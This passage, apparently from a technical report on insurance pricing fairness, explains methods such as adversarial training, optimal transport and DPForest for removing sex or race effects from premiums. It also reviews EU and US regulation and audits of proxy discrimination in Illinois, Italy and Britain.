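Adversarial training pursues the same goal in a neural network. As Lim and colleagues describe it, the first layers turn the permitted features into a set of intermediate numbers. One branch uses these numbers to predict claims, and a second branch, the adversary, uses them to guess the protected group. Training rewards the first layers for helping the claims branch and penalizes them for helping the adversary. In simplified form, they minimize

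claims error − λ × adversary's error,

where a larger λ gives more weight to hiding the group. If the intermediate numbers end up containing no information about the group, every price calculated from them satisfies parity. The insurer needs protected data for training but not for quotes.

This result also makes balance easy to restore. The insurer can refit the last layer as a GLM with a canonical link, as Wüthrich did for ordinary networks. The refit uses only the intermediate numbers, so it cannot bring back information they don't contain.

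An adversary may fail to predict the group because the information is gone or because the adversary is too weak, so an insurer should train a new, stronger model to predict the group from the finished prices. The loss of accuracy depends on λ and on how closely the useful features correlate with the group.

### Adjusting finished prices

Optimal transport can also equalize the prices themselves. The insurer ranks women and men separately by best-estimate price and pairs people at the same rank. Each person's new price is

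p_W × (women's price at that rank) + p_M × (men's price at that rank),

where p_W and p_M are the shares of women and men in the portfolio. The table applies this formula to three women and three men.

| Rank within group | Woman's original price | Man's original price | New price for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | €100 | €160 | €130 |
| Middle | €140 | €200 | €170 |
| Highest | €180 | €300 | €240 |

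Both groups now pay €130, €170 and €240, so the prices satisfy parity. Total premiums remain €1,080. If the original prices were exactly right, the new tariff is also autocalibrated. For example, the woman and man who pay €170 have expected costs of €140 and €200, which average €170. In theory, no other prices with the same distribution for both groups are closer to the best estimates in average squared distance.

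The drawback is that the woman with an expected cost of €180 now pays €240, while the man with an expected cost of €200 pays €170. The formula uses a person's rank within their own sex, so the insurer must know the customer's sex and use it to set the price. EU insurers could use such prices for internal comparisons but not for quotes.

An experiment on 234,178 Belgian motor liability policies compared this correction with DPForest and the discrimination-free price. The models predicted claim frequency, and the table gives results on the 20% of policies held back for validation. The third column shows how much of the ordinary forest's improvement over a flat rate each method lost. A statistic above 1.358 in the last column means the test rejects parity.

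| Model | Poisson deviance | Improvement lost | Parity statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | 0.357286 | 100% | – |
| Ordinary forest without sex | 0.354962 | 0% | 7.09 |
| Best estimate, with sex | 0.354830 | −5.6% | 6.26 |
| Discrimination-free price | 0.354830 | −5.6% | 6.43 |
| Optimal transport | 0.355012 | 2.2% | 2.21 |
| DPForest, 5% margin | 0.355336 | 16.1% | 1.06 |
| DPForest, 1% margin | 0.355880 | 39.5% | 1.74 |

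The discrimination-free price was as accurate as the best estimate but did little to equalize premiums, which it is not designed to do. Only DPForest passed the parity test. If both sexes are well represented in the validation data, the statistics of 7.1, 2.2 and 1.1 mean that the shares of men and women who pay less than a given price differ by at most roughly 7, 2 and 1 percentage points. Optimal transport therefore removed most of the difference while losing about an eighth as much accuracy as DPForest. DPForest has the practical advantage that insurers can use it to quote a price without knowing the customer's sex.

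Its pass is also not secure, because only the 4% and 5% margins passed out of six tested from 1% to 6%, and the same validation data was used both to choose the margin and to test it. A stricter margin did not reliably bring the tariff closer to parity. This may be partly because the best tree depth differed between margins, and averaging the trees may explain more.

Full parity may be stricter than a regulator wants. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, adjust predictions so that the groups match only at chosen points of the distribution. For example, a regulator might require that exactly two thirds of each sex pay no more than €200. In the six-person example, all three women and two of the three men originally meet that limit. Raising the third woman's price from €180 to just over €200 would satisfy the rule, while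 full parity changes all six prices. This small change preserves accuracy, but one woman pays more and nobody else benefits, so the choice of points matters. The rule also does not guarantee balance, because it only constrains the share of customers below a given price.

| Method | Requirement it aims at | Balance | Protected data needed for a quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences from group averages | Equal average premiums | Kept if the model balances | Yes |
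| Optimal transport of features | Demographic parity | Kept if the model balances | Yes |
| Adjusted claims | Same price whatever the person's sex | Needs a correction | No |
| DPTree | Demographic parity | Exact on fitting data | No |
| DPForest | Demographic parity, approximately | Close | No |
| Adversarial training | Demographic parity | Needs a refit of the last layer | No |
| Optimal transport of prices | Demographic parity | Kept if the original prices balance | Yes |
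| Discrimination-free price | No proxy discrimination | Needs a correction | No |

### Choosing among several goals

Boonen and colleagues search for a compromise between accuracy and three kinds of fairness. They measure group fairness as women's average premium divided by men's, with 1 as the ideal. For individual fairness, they find each customer's most similar neighbour and divide the difference in their premiums by the difference in their features. They report the 95th percentile of these ratios, where lower is better. Counterfactual fairness concerns what a person would pay if their sex were different. They estimate it as the median difference between women's and men's premiums among similar customers, with zero as the ideal.

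The table gives their XGBoost results for 100,000 French liability policies. Accuracy is the square root of the average squared error.

| Model | Error | Women's / men's average premium | Sensitivity to small differences | Effect of being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate, with sex | 459.10 | 0.743 | 1,398 | −19.96 |
| Unawareness | 462.37 | 0.892 | 1,400 | 1.14 |
| Differences from group averages | 465.78 | 0.946 | 1,391 | −6.17 |
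| Discrimination-free | 461.30 | 0.885 | 1,363 | 1.25 |
| Optimal transport of prices | 461.32 | 0.889 | 1,368 | 4.82 |
| Adjusted claims | 462.90 | 0.886 | 1,316 | 0.10 |
| Selected compromise | 462.71 | 0.936 | 1,272 | −1.04 |

No method is best on every measure. Using differences from group averages gives the most equal averages but the largest error, and adjusting the claims almost removes the estimated effect of sex. The result for optimal transport is hard to explain, since the formula should make the two groups' average premiums almost equal. Boonen and colleagues attribute it to the model's remaining reliance on proxies, but the formula equalizes prices whatever the model relies on, so an error in how the study applied the correction seems more likely.

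The compromise combines the premiums from the differences method and the adjusted-claims method in a small neural network. A genetic algorithm starts with 50 random versions of this network. For up to 25 rounds, it mixes and slightly alters them, then favours versions that no other version beats on all four goals. This produces a set of candidates that can improve on one goal only by doing worse on another.

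A scoring rule called TOPSIS then picks one candidate. It scales the four measures, applies weights, and calculates

closeness = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst).

Accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness each have a weight of 30%, and counterfactual fairness has 10%. Women's average premium is 94% of men's under the chosen tariff, compared with 89% under the unawareness price, and the error is less than 0.1% higher. That increase may still matter, because claims are so noisy that even a flat rate might not have a much larger error.

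The weights are also misleading, because the rule divides each measure by its overall size and accuracy hardly varies between models. In the seven rows of the table, accuracy can move a model by less than 0.002, while counterfactual fairness can move it by about 0.09 with a third of the weight. An insurer that wants accuracy to count for 30% should first scale each measure by its range. The selected tariff also needs the customer's sex for a quote, because one of its two inputs requires it.

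The study concludes that XGBoost widens unfair differences compared with a GLM, while Israni and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about average gaps between the sexes. Leaving out sex raised women's premiums in this study's liability portfolio but men's in Israni and colleagues' comprehensive portfolio. Insurers therefore need to test their own portfolios.

Boonen and colleagues also looked at which customers would find the corrected tariffs cheaper than the unawareness tariff. The corrected GLMs tended to attract people with lower claims, while the corrected XGBoost models tended to attract people with higher claims. An insurer that was alone in adopting a corrected XGBoost tariff could therefore suffer adverse selection.

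### Policies that last for decades

The price of life, disability and long-term care insurance depends on how likely a customer is to move between states such as healthy, disabled and dead over many years, so there is no single yearly claims cost to correct. Insurers estimate a rate for each possible move and set the premium so that expected premiums equal expected benefits, after discounting future payments.

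Lim and colleagues treat each kind of move as a separate claim-frequency problem. For example, the number of people who become disabled follows a Poisson distribution, with time spent healthy as the exposure. A model in which disabled people can recover has four rates. The insurer can apply any of the methods above to each rate, then combine the corrected rates into a premium. They demonstrate the approach on a simple long-term care policy, using the discrimination-free formula and data from an American survey of older people.

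Correcting each rate does not guarantee a correct premium. Suppose two groups of equal size have yearly death rates of 2% and 4%, and a policy pays €10,000 to everyone still alive after 20 years. Ignoring interest, the average expected payment is €5,548. An insurer that first averages the death rates to 3% would expect to pay only €5,438, which is 2% too little. The group with the lower death rate also makes up 60% of the survivors after 20 years. The insurer should therefore check balance and fairness on the final premium and decide whether to judge fairness among new customers or among those who remain.

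### Turning a boosted model into a tariff table

A boosted tariff can pass these tests and still be hard to explain. Israni and colleagues suggest giving regulators a ranked list of the most influential factors with short explanations. Such a list does not show how much any policyholder pays, and a factor's influence depends on the model. On the liability policies, the French bonus-malus accounted for 28% of influence in XGBoost but 16% in LASSO.

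A surrogate tariff replaces the boosted model with a table that people can read. The insurer sets every customer's age to 20, averages the boosted model's predictions, and repeats this for every other age. It merges ages with similar averages into bands, does the same for the other factors, and adds important combinations of factors. It then fits a GLM with these bands to the boosted predictions, which produces a base rate and a list of multipliers.

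The loss depends on which combinations of factors the table includes. If the boosted model predicts the observed frequencies in the four-cell portfolio exactly, a table with separate multipliers for age and region loses 21% of the model's improvement in Poisson deviance over a flat rate. Adding one multiplier for young urban drivers removes the loss. In Wüthrich's comparison on French data, a strong GLM built without a surrogate achieved about 70% of the boosted trees' improvement, so a surrogate for those trees would be worth building only if it lost less than about 30%.

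The insurer must fit the table to the corrected prices, because fitting it to claims would undo the correction, as recalibration does. If the insurer fits the table with a Poisson GLM with a log link, its total premium equals that of the corrected prices, so it keeps their balance. The correction is lost if it was made by optimal transport of prices, because those prices depend on sex and a table without sex cannot reproduce them.

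## What must insurers show regulators, and what have audits found?

A European insurer that leaves sex out of its tariff must still be able to justify the factors that correlate with sex. Colorado has gone further than most US states by drafting a statistical test for racial bias, but it had not adopted one by June 2026. Journalists, charities and researchers have tested real prices from outside and found higher prices in areas where many people belong to ethnic minorities, though this alone does not prove proxy discrimination.

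### Sex as a rating factor in EU law

A 2004 EU directive banned differences in individual premiums and benefits based on sex in new insurance contracts, but member states could keep proportionate differences if sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate data supported this. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), every member state allowed such differences for at least one kind of insurance.

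The Belgian consumers' association Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and the Court of Justice of the European Union declared it invalid in *Case C-236/09* (2011) because it had no time limit and could permanently defeat the directive's aim of equal treatment. The ruling did not depend on whether sex predicts claims. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to charge the same price in new contracts to men and women who are otherwise alike. A policy that renews automatically does not count as a new contract.

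Insurers may still collect data on customers' sex and use it to calculate reserves, monitor the mix of customers and aim advertising at men or women, as long as it does not change an individual's premium or benefits. Boonen and colleagues report that many EU insurers have stopped collecting it. Those insurers cannot measure how far their pricing factors act as proxies for sex.

The guidelines also cover factors that correlate with sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral factor puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. It is lawful if the insurer has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. The European Commission therefore permits correlated factors that are "true risk factors in their own right". A motor insurer can charge more for a larger engine, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but it cannot base the price on the driver's height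 or weight.

This test determines which factors an insurer may use, but not how much it may charge for them. Suppose a powerful engine raises any driver's expected claims by 20%. If men cost more to insure and drive most of the powerful cars, a tariff that doesn't use sex as a factor might add 30% for the engine. Engine size passes the test, yet a third of the surcharge arises because the driver is probably a man. The discrimination-free formula would remove that part, but the Commission's guidelines do not require insurers to use it.

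### The AI Act leaves out motor insurance

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if insurers use them to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in motor or home insurance. A boosted-tree model that prices compulsory car insurance is therefore not subject to the high-risk duties that would apply to the same kind of model in life insurance.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, document how the system works and allow human oversight. Life and health insurers must assess such systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them. The Act lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This removes one obstacle to measuring proxy discrimination, although customers may still refuse to provide the data. These duties were due to apply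 from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

EIOPA's opinion on AI governance and risk management, published in August 2025, explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, including most motor and home pricing. Under the opinion, insurers should check their data for bias, monitor outcomes, keep records and be able to explain results, with more effort where a system could do more harm. The opinion does not set a maximum price difference between groups or prescribe a test.

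### Colorado, New York and other American states

Colorado's law SB21-169 bans unfair discrimination in any insurance practice on grounds that include race, religion, sex, sexual orientation and disability. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) explains that the ban also covers external data, algorithms and predictive models. External data means information, such as credit scores, purchasing habits and educational attainment, that supplements or replaces traditional factors.

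A price difference between groups does not by itself break this law. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, the negative outcome for the protected group must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses. An insurer can therefore defend a higher price by showing that it matches higher expected claims.

Colorado's Regulation 10-1-1 requires insurers to document how they govern external data and the models that use it. It originally covered only individual life insurance. The state extended it to private motor and health insurance from October 2025 (InsureReinsure, *Colorado Division of Insurance expands AI governance and framework regulation*, 2025). Motor and health insurers had to file a progress report by December 2025 and comply by July 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI-Related Governance and Risk Management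 Obligations*, 2025). Their written procedures must ensure that external data is credible, relevant and appropriate for its purpose (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*, 2025).

The regulation also calls for annual reports that describe how the insurer tests for unfair discrimination, but a bulletin reissued in June 2026 waives that part of the report until Colorado adopts testing rules (ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*). Colorado was already preparing such rules for motor insurance in April 2025, when the American Academy of Actuaries' *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025) commented on the data the state planned to collect.

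New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, gives insurers more discretion. It encourages them to measure whether their underwriting or pricing has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, and to identify the variables that cause the difference. It suggests several measures, including the ratio of favourable outcomes between groups, but does not require any particular one. Insurers do not have to collect extra data on protected characteristics and may infer them using accepted statistical methods. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* points out that the letter does not settle whether insurers should compare raw outcomes or first adjust for legitimate risk factors, although an insurer could pass one test and fail the other.

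In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which individual states can issue themselves. It calls for testing to identify errors, bias and possible unfair discrimination, but it too leaves the method open. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that a December proposal in that state would also require insurers to have a way to stop unauthorized actions by AI systems.

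### Colorado's drafted test, step by step

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, released in September 2023, is the most detailed of these tests. It applied only to life insurance. For premiums, the insurer would have followed these steps every year:

1. Estimate each customer's race or ethnicity from their name and address, using four categories: Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, and white.
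2. Fit a linear regression of the premium per $1,000 of cover on the estimated groups. The insurer may adjust for policy type, amount of cover, age, sex and tobacco use.
3. Check whether any group pays significantly more than white customers, and whether the difference is at least 5% of the average premium. If not, stop.
4. Fit a regression of the premium on all the insurer's variables, both traditional and external.
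5. Fit the same regression again with the estimated groups added.
6. Compare the coefficients of the external variables. If any coefficient changes, the insurer must treat that variable as unfairly discriminatory and correct the problem.

A parallel test applied to approvals, with a limit of five percentage points.

The last three steps are based on the idea that a proxy loses part of its apparent effect once the model includes the characteristic it stands for. The two-class portfolio, with unawareness prices of €120 and €360, shows why the insurer's choice of outcome for the regression matters. Members of group A pay on average €144 more than members of group B, a difference equal to 60% of the average premium, so the tariff goes on to the second stage.

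| Outcome in the regression | Effect of class x2, group omitted | Effect of class x2, group included | Effect of group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | €240 | €240 | €0 |
| Claims cost | €240 | €150 | €150 |

When claims are the outcome, adding group to the regression lowers the effect of x2 from €240 to €150, the difference between the two discrimination-free prices. When premiums are the outcome, adding group changes no coefficients, because the tariff depends only on class and class therefore explains every premium exactly. The Colorado draft used premiums, so its test would never find a proxy if the regression reproduced the insurer's tariff. Any change in a coefficient would result from the regression's failure to reproduce that tariff.

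A regression on claims also misses proxies that consist of several factors. In the version of the four-cell portfolio where only the combination of age and region revealed a driver's group, neither coefficient changes when the regression includes group. The test would find the proxy only if the regression also had a term for that combination. Flexible models use many such combinations, so this is a serious weakness in a test for machine-learning tariffs.

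The final step is also too strict because it sets no minimum change. In real data, adding a variable nearly always moves other coefficients slightly, so almost any insurer that reached this step would have to change something. No step compares premiums with claims, although the law makes losses relevant to whether discrimination is unfair.

Small insurers would face a weaker test, because having fewer customers makes their estimates less precise. Suppose a small insurer's Black customers pay 10% more than its white customers, with a standard error of 6%. The difference is not statistically significant, so the insurer stops at step 3 even though the estimate is twice the 5% tolerance. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* proposes equivalence testing instead, in which the insurer has to show that the gap is within the tolerance. An insurer passes if its 90% confidence interval runs from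 1% to 4%, and fails if it runs from 7% to 12%. An interval from −2% to 8% is inconclusive, and the insurer has to collect more data.

Life insurers objected to Colorado's approach before the test appeared. Morelli's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance* quotes their trade association, the American Council of Life Insurers, as calling an earlier draft on governance "extremely prescriptive". In June 2024 the association proposed its own version of the test. This version gave insurers more choice over outcomes, adjustments and methods of estimating race, and tested for differences between groups that the model's output did not already explain. That last change would make the test much weaker. In the two-class example, the model's output explains every premium, so the tariff would pass despite its proxy discrimination.

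### Estimating race from names and addresses

Most American insurers do not record race, so these tests usually rely on estimates. Colorado's draft required a method known as BIFSG, which combines first name, surname and place of residence. Without the first name, the formula is

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / total,

where the total adds up the same product for every racial group. Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. If an area is home to 0.02% of all Black residents and 0.005% of all white residents, the probability that someone there with this surname is Black is 0.012/(0.012 + 0.002), or 86%. In an area where the two shares are reversed, the probability is 27%. The same person would therefore count as Black at one address and white at the other.

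*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* measured the consequences using data on 1.85 million registered voters in North Carolina, who had stated their own race. The researchers matched each voter to the average motor premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode. They then estimated each voter's race with BIFSG and assigned the voter to the most probable group.

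About 81% of these labels were correct, but the method labelled nearly a third of Black voters as white, and more than a fifth of the people it labelled Black were white. The table shows how many more dollars per month each group paid than white voters. The second column isolates the effect of mixing people from different groups under one label. The last two columns adjust for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment.

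| Group | Stated race | Mixing alone | Estimated race | Stated race, adjusted | Estimated race, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

When the group labelled white contains many Black voters and the group labelled Black contains many white voters, the two groups' averages move closer together. This mixing alone would cut the measured gap between Black and white voters by more than a third.

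But the estimates overstated that gap by 29%, because the errors were not random. The method was more likely to label voters Black in mostly Black areas and white in mostly white areas. Because premiums also differ between these areas, it sorted people partly by the price of insurance where they lived. Adjusting for local conditions did not remove the error.

An insurer could fail this test even if its true gap is within the tolerance, or pass even if the gap exceeds it. The size of the error may be unusual, because premiums in the study depend only on postcode, age and sex. In a real portfolio, accident records and vehicles also affect the price, so address would matter less.

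The study recommends that regulators treat results based on estimated race as a reason to investigate rather than a verdict. It also describes an alternative the British government has considered, in which a trusted third party could hold people's stated ethnicity, link it to premiums and report only the results for each group. The insurer would never see an individual's ethnicity. Better estimates, for example from models that account for local economic conditions, may also help.

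### Credit scores and race in the United States

An early audit by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows why charging one group more is different from proxy discrimination. In 2007 the FTC reported to Congress on credit-based insurance scores, using motor policies and claims from five insurers in 2000 and 2001. It took race and ethnicity data from Social Security records and other sources, and ran the coefficient comparison with claims as the outcome.

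Adding credit scores to the model raised the average predicted cost of Black customers by 10% and that of Hispanic customers by 4.2%. The FTC then re-estimated the effect of the scores in a model that included race and ethnicity. This reduced the increase by only 1.1 percentage points for Black customers and 0.7 points for Hispanic customers, which is the part that came from scores acting as a proxy for race and ethnicity. The rest arose because people with low scores claimed more within every racial group, and Black and Hispanic customers were more likely to have low scores.

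The industry cited the report to defend credit scoring. Consumer groups objected that insurers had supplied the data voluntarily, and one FTC commissioner dissented partly for this reason. The finding does not settle whether insurers should use credit scores that past discrimination may have lowered.

### Illinois insurers and minority areas

In 2017 the news organization ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports compared car insurance quotes with average claims costs by area. Insurers often charged more in areas with large minority populations than in white areas with similar claims costs. In 2026 *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* reanalysed the Illinois quotes, which cover 34 insurers and 923 postcodes. Every quote is for the same driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. In 104 of the postcodes, at least half the residents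 are not white.

The average quote in these 104 postcodes was $482 a year, 35% more than the $356 average in the others. The state's figure for average claims per insured vehicle was only 12% higher there. After adjusting for this figure and for whether the postcode was in Chicago, the study found that all 34 insurers charged more in majority-minority areas, with differences ranging from $34 to $158 a year.

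All 34 insurers failed the study's test, which required a gap below $18.51 (5% of the average premium) and a ratio between the two prices of 0.80 to 1.25. This result depends heavily on the first limit, since 17 insurers would have passed on the ratio alone, judging by the study's confidence intervals. The 34 results are also not fully independent, because some insurers belong to the same group. For example, two State Farm companies have identical estimated gaps.

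Insurers replied in 2017 that average claims for a whole area are an imperfect measure of the risk each company faces. The objection is reasonable. The claims data cover 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017, and the adjusted model explains less than half of the variation in prices on average. Some of the remaining gap could reflect real differences in cost. But every quote was for the same driver, so differences in driving record, vehicle or credit history cannot explain the gap.

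The 2026 study also used the coefficient comparison to look for proxy discrimination. It first corrected the usual standard error formula, which treats the coefficients from the two regressions as if they came from unrelated samples, although both regressions use the same quotes. An unusual sample tends to shift both coefficients together, so their difference is much more stable than either one. The correction reduced the standard error of the difference by 92% on average and raised the number of insurers with a statistically significant change from none to all 34. The study then labelled 16 of them proxy discriminators because the coefficient changed by more than 10%.

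That label claims more than the test can support. The variable the study tested was the state's own figure for claims costs, so the result does not identify any rating factor that acts as a proxy. The outcome was also the premium, as in Colorado's draft. In a linear regression, the change in the coefficient must equal

(price gap in minority areas) × (slope of minority status on claims cost).

The second term depends only on the postcodes. The published figures imply that it is about 0.09 for each of the four insurers in the table below. Any insurer with a price gap will therefore show a change in the coefficient, so the second test adds no independent evidence to the first.

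| Insurer | Price gap | Change in coefficient | Labelled a proxy discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | $158 | 12.5% | Yes |
| Farmers Automobile | $127 | 22.2% | Yes |
| State Farm Mutual | $92 | 7.4% | No |
| USAA Casualty | $35 | 11.5% | Yes |

State Farm Mutual does not receive the label, although its gap is more than twice USAA Casualty's. The percentage change is larger when the original coefficient is small, so the rule tends to flag insurers whose prices respond weakly to the state's claims figure. The study presents its results as an illustration of the method, not a definitive audit of any company. Its evidence for higher prices in minority areas is much stronger than its evidence for proxy discrimination.

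### Birthplace and sex in Italian quotes

Auditors can establish direct discrimination more easily, because they can change one characteristic and keep the rest the same. Fabris and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, requested quotes for invented drivers from a price comparison website. Both birthplace and sex directly affected the price. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos was quoted over €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. Drivers born in some Italian cities were also quoted more than those born in others. Some quotes requested directly from one insurer's website showed the same kind of effect.

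The researchers did not need claims data to reach this conclusion, and the EU ban on sex-based prices applies even where expected costs differ. Years of driving in Italy would measure experience on Italian roads more directly than birthplace, which an insurer might defend as a predictor of that experience. The audit used invented drivers, so it cannot show how many real customers paid these prices, and the most extreme differences may affect few people. It also cannot detect proxy discrimination, because the researchers held all other factors fixed.

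### Ethnicity and British motor premiums

In 2022 the British charity Citizens Advice examined about 18,000 car insurance costs reported by people who had sought its help with debt. People of colour paid about £250 a year more on average than white people. The charity also collected 649 quotes for invented customers in different areas, and prices were about £280 a year higher in areas where people of colour made up more than half the population. The charity did not think that crime, deprivation or road accidents could explain the difference.

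The Association of British Insurers replied that insurers do not use ethnicity to set prices, which addresses direct discrimination but not proxy discrimination. But the audit does not prove proxy discrimination. The debt clients may differ from other drivers in vehicle, claims history and level of cover, and the charity did not have each insurer's claims data for each area. To separate risk from proxy effects, it would have needed to know whether people of different ethnicities in the same area, with the same rating factors, cost insurers different amounts.

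Since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required British firms to monitor whether some groups of customers receive worse outcomes than others. Unlike an outside auditor, an insurer can compare its premiums with its own claims, but it needs some information about ethnicity to do this for ethnic groups.

### Whether machine learning made the differences larger

None of these audits isolates the effect of machine learning. The policies the FTC studied date from 2000 and 2001, before insurers commonly used boosted trees for pricing. The Illinois, Italian and British audits recorded insurers' quotes, but the auditors did not know which models had produced them. A GLM with postcode as a factor could produce every pattern they found. Quotes also include expenses, profit margins and adjustments for how customers react to prices, so a difference between groups may not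 come from the claims model.

The study of ethnicity in a multinational insurer's motor portfolio came closer, because it combined real claims with recorded ethnicity. But its prices came from neural networks that the researchers built, and no customer paid those prices. Comparisons of GLMs and boosted trees on public data have the same limitation.

A regulator could answer the question with data that only insurers hold. It would ask a company that uses boosted trees to also fit a GLM to the same policies and factors, then calculate pure premiums from both models for the same customers. With claims and stated ethnicity for at least a sample of those customers, the regulator could measure how far each set of premiums is from prices free of proxy discrimination. Comparing premiums would also reveal proxies made up of several factors, which comparing coefficients can miss.
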